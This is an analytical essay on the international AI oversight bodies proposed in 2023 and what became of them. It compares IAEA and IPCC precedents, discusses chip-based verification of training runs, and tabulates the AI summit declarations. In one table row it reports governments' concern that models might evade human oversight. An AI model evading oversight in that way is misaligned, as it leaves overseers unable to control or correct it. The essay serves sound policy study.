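# The international AI bodies and treaties proposed in 2023, and what became of them

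## What was proposed in 2023, and by whom

In 2023 the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, a number of academics and the Secretary-General of the United Nations called for new international bodies to oversee AI. Most of them were concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the proposed designs were modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments have since created a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations and, in several countries, institutes that test advanced models, but they have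 not created an international inspectorate.

### The two models, and two kinds of agreement

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology while watching for possible violations, as Global News put it in a report on the AI proposals. This monitoring role attracted people worried about AI. Governments declare their nuclear material and sites, and inspectors visit and take measurements. If the measurements do not match the declaration, the agency's staff refer the matter to its board, which can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency does not punish states itself, and its inspectors can enter because the state has agreed to admit them in a legally binding text.

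The IPCC reviews the published science on climate change and summarizes it for governments, but does not carry out inspections. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) report in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. Member states nominate the experts. State representatives review the key documents line by line with the scientists and approve them by consensus, but may not make changes that contradict the underlying scientific report. The panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and governments can ignore its findings without breaking any rule.

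A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force. States sign a treaty before they ratify it, or formally accept it as binding, and some signatories never ratify. A declaration is a text that governments endorse without legal obligation, though they may honour it for years. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made much the same distinction at his press conference of 12 June 2023 (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He told reporters that a ban on autonomous weapons needs international law, which only member states can make. For fast-moving technology he leaned towards "soft law", such as norms and codes of conduct, because binding rules written today would probably be out of date tomorrow. His own planned code of conduct for digital platforms was soft law that governments and companies would follow voluntarily, and he meant to issue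 it without a vote of the General Assembly.

### May to July: an inspectorate, a UN agency and four institutions

Neither borrowed idea was new by May 2023. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Nicolas Miailhe that called for an intergovernmental panel on AI, and an April 2023 article in The Economist in which Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an international agency. In May, the people building AI systems joined these calls.

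On 22 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist published a short post, *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. For efforts to build such systems they wanted "something like an IAEA". This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power ("compute"). It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a system and set the level of security they had to keep. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had some hope that the scheme was workable, because very large training runs use a lot of compute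 and energy, which could be tracked.

The founders also proposed that companies first voluntarily adopt some of what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries then write it into their own rules. The international body would come "eventually". They wanted it to deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would not need licences or face audits. The founders placed the systems of 2023, including their own, below it, so the authority would have had nothing to inspect at the time.

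The same post also made a more drastic proposal, which has received less attention. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, with the new organisation backing the agreement.

Altman and colleagues argued that nobody could reliably stop superintelligence, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders grows, so a ban would take something like global surveillance. Both trends would also cause problems for the inspectorate they proposed. Outsiders who cannot find every builder to enforce a ban may not be able to find them all for audits either. The best reply is probably that developers have less reason to hide from an agency that lets them carry on. That is plausible for companies but less so for a government running a secret military programme.

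Guterres took up the idea three weeks later, saying at the June press conference that he would be "favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create one.

On 18 July the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity, and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC as possible models. The IAEA inspects, ICAO sets standards for air travel and the IPCC summarises research, and these jobs need different powers. Guterres said the new body should establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance,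 which is well beyond what the IPCC does. He also acknowledged differences between AI and nuclear technology. Powerful models were already in public hands, AI tools could cross borders and leave very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. As an immediate step he convened an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

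The fullest treatment also came in July, from Ho and ten colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who would later chair the International AI Safety Report. The group identified eight functions that an international effort might have to perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping governments implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The group found that existing bodies had made early efforts at consensus and standards but provided little implementation support, oversight or certification. It then grouped the functions into four possible institutions.

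In "International Institutions for Advanced AI", Lewis Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI that would assess evidence, with the IPCC as one model. They thought the aim worthwhile but doubted that the Commission could achieve it. It would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, politics could influence the work, because there was no discipline as robust as climate science to protect it. A smaller and less official panel might respond faster.

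The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help national regulators apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues ranked the forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a more intrusive form, an organisation reviews whether each country has adopted and enforced good rules, as ICAO does for aviation and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for money laundering. In the most intrusive form, which resembles the IAEA's work, inspectors look for large data centres and enter them. Ho and colleagues warned that consensus gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Negotiators found verification contentious for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

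They explained why a state would join more specifically than anyone else that year. Members might get access to AI technology or computing resources that non-members did not. Countries might refuse to import AI from a state that the organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. Many states that are not full FATF members already adopt its standards because they see an advantage in it.

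The remaining two institutions would do research and spread benefits. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership like the vaccine alliance Gavi, would acquire or develop advanced systems and make them available to countries that the market serves badly. The difficulty is that the most useful systems to share might also be the most dangerous. An AI Safety Project would gather researchers, computing power and models in one place, as the particle physics laboratory CERN does for physicists, if companies gave it access to their models. Ho and colleagues did not claim that these four institutions were the best grouping.

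### September and October: from treaties to a fact-finding panel

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran the start-up Inflection, published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in September. The book is about "containment", meaning the technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that keep a technology under society's control, and it closes with ten steps towards it. In the step on alliances, states would harmonise their laws and conclude treaties, modelled on nuclear ones, to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. Suleyman also wanted an AI Audit Authority to establish facts about the largest models and check when they crossed capability thresholds. An earlier step is also about auditing, and a review in Issues in Science and Technology quotes him as saying that safety measures "will struggle to be effective" if nobody can verify them.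 He considered national licensing too. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he attributed the safety of aircraft to "an extremely strict licensing regime", and Axios reported that he thought controls like those on technology exports to China could also limit who develops the most powerful AI at home.

Six weeks later, Suleyman made a much milder proposal with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt and Suleyman (2023), *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, appeared in the Financial Times on 19 October, shortly before the British government hosted its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and should gain one before they risked over-regulating it. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) to report regularly on which models existed, what they could do, who was deploying them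 and where they might be in three years. The panel would be cheap to run. It would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, which Schmidt and Suleyman thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest.

The proposed IPAIS was modelled on the IPCC but differed from it in two ways. First, computer scientists would staff and lead it "rather than political appointees or diplomats", whereas government representatives approve the IPCC's key documents line by line. That procedure is slow, but it makes it hard for a government to disown an IPCC summary afterwards. A panel of scientists alone could write faster and more bluntly, though governments could ignore it more easily. Second, the IPAIS would have had less access to evidence. Climate scientists publish most of what they know, but companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI, and the panel would have had no legal power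 to demand it. Schmidt and Suleyman expected that a trusted panel would put pressure on companies to report to it, and it would collect whatever was public about those that did not.

A fuller version followed on 27 October from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had seven authors, including Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as well as Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They wanted the panel to "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority" and to begin as a pure fact-finding exercise. They went further than the newspaper article by proposing that the panel help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed, with the aim that its benchmarks would win international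 recognition. The panel would respect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. The proposal left funding, international buy-in and protection from politics for "further discussion".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed creating international AI bodies in stages, modelled on existing institutions. In Milmo (2023), *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, an interview printed two days before the Carnegie text, he proposed to start with something like the IPCC and "build up from there". An equivalent of CERN for AI safety research would follow, and then "maybe there's some kind of equivalent one day of the IAEA", which would audit AI systems. He told The Guardian that none of the analogies was directly applicable, but that governments could learn from them. He also imagined a safety mark for models that had passed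 perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 tests. According to the same report, British officials supported an IPCC-style panel and thought it belonged under the UN.

### Where the proposals part ways

Only some of AI's leaders asked for an IAEA for AI in 2023, though people often remember the year for that request. Altman wanted an inspectorate with power to impose restrictions, Amodei signed a proposal for a panel with no authority over anyone, and Hassabis wanted a panel soon and perhaps an inspectorate later. Those who asked for strong powers did not ask for them immediately. The OpenAI founders wrote "eventually", Hassabis said "one day", and Ho and colleagues tied monitoring to a "future governance regime". The panel would have had the least power, and its backers said it could be achieved at once.

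Guterres was clearest on membership. He wanted a universal approach and thought the UN was the ideal place for it, which would bring in every government, including the United States and China. The IPAIS proposal called for experts from around the world but did not specify which states would have to take part. OpenAI's founders wrote of "major governments" and named none. Ho and colleagues saw a dilemma. Rules matter most for countries whose firms are at the frontier, and a small group of like-minded states can agree on rules quickly but may find it harder to enlist other states later. They also thought that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that the major powers might share an interest in safe systems.

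The panel needed no threshold for oversight, since it would survey the whole field. The inspectorate's reach would depend mostly on its threshold, but nobody put a number on it. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is an imperfect proxy. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a $100 million model would cost about $10 million to train two years later and $1 million after four. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed. Each year, developers could therefore train more capable models without reaching a fixed compute threshold. An agency would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each revision would bring in more developers.

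Whether a proposal needs a treaty depends on the powers it would grant. Governments can set up a panel to write reports by passing a resolution, and a foundation could fund one without them. An agency with the right to enter a data centre in another country needs that country's binding consent, or it must rely on the company's goodwill. The OpenAI founders did not mention a treaty, though the last stage of their plan would almost certainly need one. Suleyman's book is the exception, since it calls for treaties. Guterres called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons that function without human control, to be concluded by 2026, but he did not ask for one for the new AI entity.

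### Six tests

These proposals differ on six questions, which also apply to whatever governments have built since. The first four concern what a body does, the fifth whether its rules are binding, and the sixth whether it covers the two countries whose companies lead in AI. A promise to do one of these things does not count as doing it. "Asked for" is a generous reading in places. Altman and colleagues, for instance, assumed there would be safety standards but did not say who would write them.

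| Test | What would meet it | Who asked for it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | A standing international body regularly reviews what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries, and reports to governments | Ho and colleagues; Schmidt and Suleyman; Suleyman and colleagues; Hassabis, as the starting point; Guterres, as one possible model |
| Setting standards | Countries adopt common safety standards for frontier AI | Ho and colleagues; Guterres; Suleyman's book, as harmonised laws; Altman and colleagues, by assumption |
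| Verifying | An international body checks by inspection or measurement that developers or states comply | Altman and colleagues, above a threshold; Suleyman's book, as audits; Guterres, who spoke of "monitoring" without giving a method; Ho and colleagues and Hassabis, as a later possibility |
| Restricting or enforcing | An international body can limit development or deployment, or a breach carries a real cost | Altman and colleagues; Suleyman's book, as a curb on the spread of dangerous capabilities; Ho and colleagues, through trade and access to technology |
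| Legal force | A treaty on AI is in force and binds the states that matter | Suleyman's book; Ho and colleagues, as something states may eventually need; Guterres, for autonomous weapons only |
| Both the United States and China | Both governments belong to the body or accept the obligation | Guterres, by implication; Ho and colleagues, as a preference for covering every frontier state |

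## What the nuclear and climate precedents show

Governments took eleven years to get from the first formal plan for international control of atomic energy to an agency with inspectors, and thirteen more to bring into force a treaty that obliges most states to admit them. A climate treaty was in force within six years of the IPCC's founding, but it required much less of governments.

These histories are good evidence of what each kind of body needs to work and how long governments take to grant it, but weaker evidence about AI. The atomic bomb arrived only once, and nobody can test how 1946 would have gone with different politicians. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and finds that scholars concede both points.

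### How the IAEA checks a state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They must also place all their nuclear material and activities under the IAEA's checks, called "safeguards" (IAEA, 2015). The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which officials gather information about a state, choose which checks to make there, carry them out and draw a formal conclusion.

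Along with its declaration of nuclear material, the state gives the IAEA the designs of its facilities. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the inspections that follow to a bank audit. An inspector compares a plant's records with the state's reports to the IAEA, then checks that the material is there, which can involve counting or weighing containers, measuring their radiation or sending a small sample to a laboratory. Seals, cameras and almost 300 unattended monitoring systems cover the time between visits.

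The IAEA may carry out routine inspections only at the "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow. If a state's explanations do not satisfy the agency, it may carry out a special inspection under defined procedures. Neither kind of inspection is well suited to finding a plant that the state never declared, so the agency relies on the Additional Protocol for that. This second legal document lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples elsewhere.

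Many states have not accepted the Additional Protocol. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could give that assurance only about the material they had declared. The agency that people want to copy for AI could therefore give its full assurance for fewer than half of the states it inspects, 67 years after its founding.

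The IAEA's statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out what happens after a breach. The inspectors' report goes through the Director General to the Board of Governors, which calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply in a reasonable time, the Board may suspend the agency's assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the members may vote to suspend the state's rights. These penalties hurt only a state that wants something from the agency. Economic sanctions and military action are left to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them. No country has a veto on the Board, which decides such questions by majority. A permanent member may therefore be unable to keep a report from reaching the Council, but it can still prevent the Council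 from acting on it.

Iran has been through most of these steps, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then carried out inspections, found a violation and reported it, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, a decision that Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) describes as a response to the American withdrawal.

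So the inspectors could confirm the programme only after someone had publicly revealed where to look. They lost some of their access when the political deal behind it collapsed. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same trouble finding undeclared data centres, which are the ones that most need inspecting.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments are also involved at the start and end of an IPCC assessment, but scientists do most of the work in between. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the process begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The Panel, made up of member governments, then agrees on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau, a group of scientists elected to oversee the assessment, selects the authors from among them.

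IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed research but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves. An AI panel would need that exception far more, because much of its evidence would be inside companies. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second draft and on a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. The authors must consider every comment, and at least two editors per chapter make sure they do. The IPCC eventually publishes the comments and replies.

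Governments then endorse the result in one of three ways, depending on the document (IPCC, 2024). They "approve" the summary line by line. They "adopt" the Synthesis Report, which draws the volumes together, section by section. They "accept" the long chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated each sentence. The procedures set out in IPCC (2013) date from 1999, eleven years after the panel's founding, and governments had amended them seven times by 2013.

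The line-by-line session is a negotiation. *Governmental Approval* describes it, partly from De Pryck's own observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. A session usually lasts a week. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet with the authors at the back of the room. If many do, a formal contact group meets under two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If the dispute remains unresolved, the governments can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. They can rarely rewrite it against the authors' wishes without damaging the IPCC's reputation, which gives the authors some leverage. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, until he and his colleagues threatened to resign.

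Governments do remove or soften important material. De Pryck describes fights during the approval of a report on cutting emissions, over a graph of emissions by country income group and over a paragraph on whether the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors suggested that the text had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them. *Politics of Approval* also traces government pressure to stages well before the final week, including the election of the bureau, the wording of the outline and the nomination of authors.

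In exchange, governments are supposed to stand by the result. Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair, overstated their commitment when he told a UN summit in 2009 that they had "full ownership" of the panel's findings. After approving the 2018 special report on warming of 1.5°C, the United States asked the IPCC to note in the minutes that approval did not mean endorsing all of the report's findings. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report.

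### Counting the years

The main steps in both bodies' histories have known dates, so their progress can be compared with progress on AI. The last column gives the number of calendar years from the first step in each history.

| Precedent | Date | What happened | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the UN | 0 |
| Nuclear | December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an atomic energy agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech | 7 |
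| Nuclear | October 1956 | Governments approve the IAEA's statute | 10 |
| Nuclear | July 1957 | The statute enters into force | 11 |
| Nuclear | July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature | 22 |
| Nuclear | March 1970 | The NPT enters into force | 24 |
| Climate | 1988 | Two UN agencies set up the IPCC | 0 |
| Climate | 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first assessment | 2 |
| Climate | 1992 | Governments adopt the UN climate convention | 4 |
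| Climate | 1994 | The convention enters into force | 6 |

The Baruch Plan would have had nations give up dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation, which would also have controlled the raw materials. Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame its failure on emerging Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to secure America's lead.

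Eisenhower's proposal was smaller and offered governments something they wanted. Under the resulting statute, the agency would promote nuclear energy, store material that members chose to contribute, and inspect mainly the projects it assisted. States could also volunteer other activities for safeguards. The statute needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It could have taken effect without either superpower, but both joined.

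The IAEA's Board approved its first safeguards rules in 1961, four years after the agency was founded, and those rules covered only small reactors. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, the Board extended them to large reactors in 1964 and to reprocessing and fuel plants by 1968. A new AI agency might also spend years working out what its inspectors should look at.

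### A fair pace for AI

OpenAI's founders called for an inspectorate on 22 May 2023, three years and four months before October 2026. By April 1957, the same length of time after Eisenhower's speech, governments had approved the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute and were ratifying it. By October 1949, the same length of time after the Baruch Plan, the plan was dead and the Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb. The AI inspectorate is late compared with the agency, though its absence is unremarkable given what happened to the Baruch Plan.

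Neither timeline fits the 2023 proposals well. The OpenAI proposal was much less sweeping than the Baruch Plan, since companies would have kept their systems, but it also asked the leaders to accept restrictions without offering them much in return. Eisenhower spoke for a government that had the technology and could share it. The 2023 calls were articles, speeches, a book and a research paper, and none was a draft that governments could vote on. Other agencies widen the range of timelines. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives dates for two: the aviation body ICAO opened in 1947 under a 1944 convention, and the International Maritime Organization opened in 1958 under a 1948 one. Even after governments agree on a text, an agency can take three to ten years to open.

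A reasonable standard for late 2026 is probably a text under negotiation for a modest agency, with benefits for members. It would be unfair to expect a universal duty to accept inspection, which took the nuclear powers and their neighbours 24 years. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025, so on the IPCC's timetable governments would adopt a treaty in 2029, though the IPCC had more robust science to summarise.

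It may be fair to give the AI proposals as much time as the nuclear ones took, but that may not matter if AI develops faster. Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it was established in 1957. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in mid-2023 would open in early 2027. International nuclear inspection was proposed in 1946, but a general duty to accept it did not take effect until 1970. The same delay for AI would last until 2047. OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, or by 2033.

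Time alone did not produce agreement on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people seriously considered giving up a nuclear monopoly and listened to proposals that would normally look naive, but governments let it pass without an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, agreement on AI depends on whether Washington and Beijing come to see restraint as in their own interest, which could take two years or never happen.

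AI has had no Hiroshima to unite governments, as critics of the nuclear analogy often point out. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it reached the UN only ten months after Hiroshima.

### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

The most serious objection to an IAEA for AI is that inspectors would find it hard to keep count of AI models, because models are files. Anyone who gets hold of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can easily copy them. The Carnegie paper contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require scarce materials and programmes so large that even governments struggle to hide them. Hatz found several other recurring objections in the literature: private firms lead in AI, whereas states controlled the early nuclear work; the technology changes faster than institutions respond; and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

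The objection about private firms looks the weakest. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors already visit privately owned plants, because governments that ratified the treaty passed laws requiring the owners to let them in. Governments could pass similar laws for data centres. The Carnegie paper makes the narrower point that an AI treaty would have to spell out what the companies must do.

Supporters answer the main objection by proposing to count computing hardware, since they cannot count software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the hardware is in one respect easier to control than nuclear material. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have one to three. He also argues that training sites are easy to detect. If training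 runs kept growing as they have, a single run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

The accounting in Belfield's scheme would resemble the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Data centres would file anonymised reports on how much they were running. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from Shavit (2023), and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could then visit and compare what they found with the reports. Countries would have an incentive to take part because those that refused safeguards could not import the chips.

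Scholars who have studied nuclear verification are cautiously favourable about it as a precedent for AI. According to Hatz, Baker (2023) concluded that the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear treaties have handled, provided that states check hardware and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) favour governing AI through computing power, but they note two differences between chips and uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. Publishing a trained model's weights also has no nuclear equivalent, and it would let people use a dangerous model without having the hardware to train it.

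Enriched uranium also stays unused while it is under seal in a store, whereas a chip in a declared data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. An inspector who counts chips therefore learns how much somebody could train, but would need the usage reports to learn what they did train. Hickey (2024), also in Hatz's review, draws a similar lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that inspectors need to be able to tell permitted systems from banned ones.

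Inspectors could probably verify compute well enough to catch a very large training run in a country that had agreed to the checks. The checks would do little to show who holds a finished model or what they do with it, so they would not cover the limits on deployment that OpenAI's founders wanted.

The usual answer to the worry that technology outruns treaties is to make thresholds revisable. Regulators use computing power as a proxy for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after training. Belfield took 10^26 operations as the standard that had emerged by September 2024, and wrote that officials meant it to rise so that it would affect only a few developers. But reaching a given capability takes less computing power over time, so a capability that alarmed an agency two years earlier would fall below a rising threshold, while lowering the threshold would mean inspecting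 more firms. Nuclear inspectors do not face this choice, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his scheme much less attractive.

The chip bargain also has a political weakness. The United States and its partners control most of the supply, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Carnegie paper describes the dilemma of depriving China of technology while giving it a reason to behave responsibly. To Beijing, an offer of chips in return for inspection could look a lot like the Baruch Plan.

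### What five arms-control agreements did

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, they examined its purpose, powers and governance, and a violation of its rules. Their main conclusion is that an agreement on AI would need robust verification.

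The Biological Weapons Convention is their best evidence. It entered into force in 1975 with no means of verifying compliance, and members report on themselves. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its extent only from defectors. Experts began working on verification measures in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection: the risk to companies' proprietary information, and the American view that a cheat could still hide its work in undeclared facilities. AI companies would certainly raise the first objection, and the second applies to any regime that relies on declarations.

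The precedents give less support to the idea that verification is enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the other member has no right to refuse. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons and did not cooperate with investigators. The members suspended its rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria at the Security Council. Russia also stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In both cases, other governments knew about the breach but did not restore compliance.

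Wasil and colleagues compared only five agreements on dangerous technologies, all of which governments had already concluded. The comparison leaves out proposals that never became agreements, such as the Baruch Plan, so it cannot show what makes states sign, though it does suggest some reasons they stay. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate both help members with peaceful uses of the technology they police. Both also reserve influence for states with advanced industries, and 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to the leading nuclear countries. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide everything by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the lists of controlled goods, and there is no procedure for expelling it.

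Hatz is less critical of the analogy as a whole. She argues that the nuclear record can be useful even where AI differs from it, because it provides concepts and lessons from failed plans, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious ideas. Her argument is persuasive about the failed plans, but it should not count as much support for copying the IAEA. Most of the works she reviewed on that proposal stress its limits. She also included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, so works by scholars who thought the comparison pointless are less likely to be among the 43.

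### One agency or several

Many of the scholars in Hatz's review doubt that any single institution should be copied for AI, and some expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge. The Carnegie paper makes this case at length and divides the work into four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. Climate policy already works this way, with the IPCC for science, separate treaties on greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, several funds, and smaller clubs of governments, cities and banks.

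Under this arrangement, different groups of states can join different bodies, so a dispute between the United States and China over surveillance need not stop them from sharing a scientific panel. Governments can also start with voluntary texts instead of waiting for treaties to be ratified. But without a coordinator, the bodies may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival.

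Almost any outcome short of a single world agency would count as a regime complex, even a dozen discussion forums with no inspectors, so the forecast is hard to get wrong. The 2023 proposals need a more specific test, which is whether any body in the complex carries out inspections.

A club of governments could provide some enforcement without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989, lists countries whose laws don't meet its standards, and private banks then reduce their dealings with those countries. The Carnegie paper suggests that a similar body could rate countries on AI and discourage companies from investing where the rules are weak. The paper also warns that China and others could set up a competing club, and that poorer countries might see the ratings as rules set by rich countries.

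## The AI summits: what governments signed and refused to sign

Governments held four summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each ended with one declaration, except Seoul, which ended with two. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China signed. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, while the New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". None of the summits founded or proposed an inspectorate.

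Signatures are evidence of what wording governments were willing to accept in public, because diplomats argue over the texts beforehand and governments sometimes refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. But signatures are poor evidence of what governments do. A government can sign a paragraph on safety testing and never test a model, and Britain kept its AI testing institute running after it refused to sign.

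The table follows these official texts and lists: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reprints all the Seoul documents; the Paris statement as posted on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025); and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

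| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China | On severe risk | What signatories undertook | Body founded or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible from the most capable models | To study the risks together, make their own national policies and meet again in 2024 | None; support for a research network |
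| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Only "the broad range of risks" | To support AI safety institutes and cooperation between them | A network of institutes, as an ambition |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight | To work on thresholds for severe risk and aim for proposals before the Paris summit | None |
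| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Nothing | To start the scientific panel and dialogue already agreed at the UN | Support for the two UN bodies; an incubator for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
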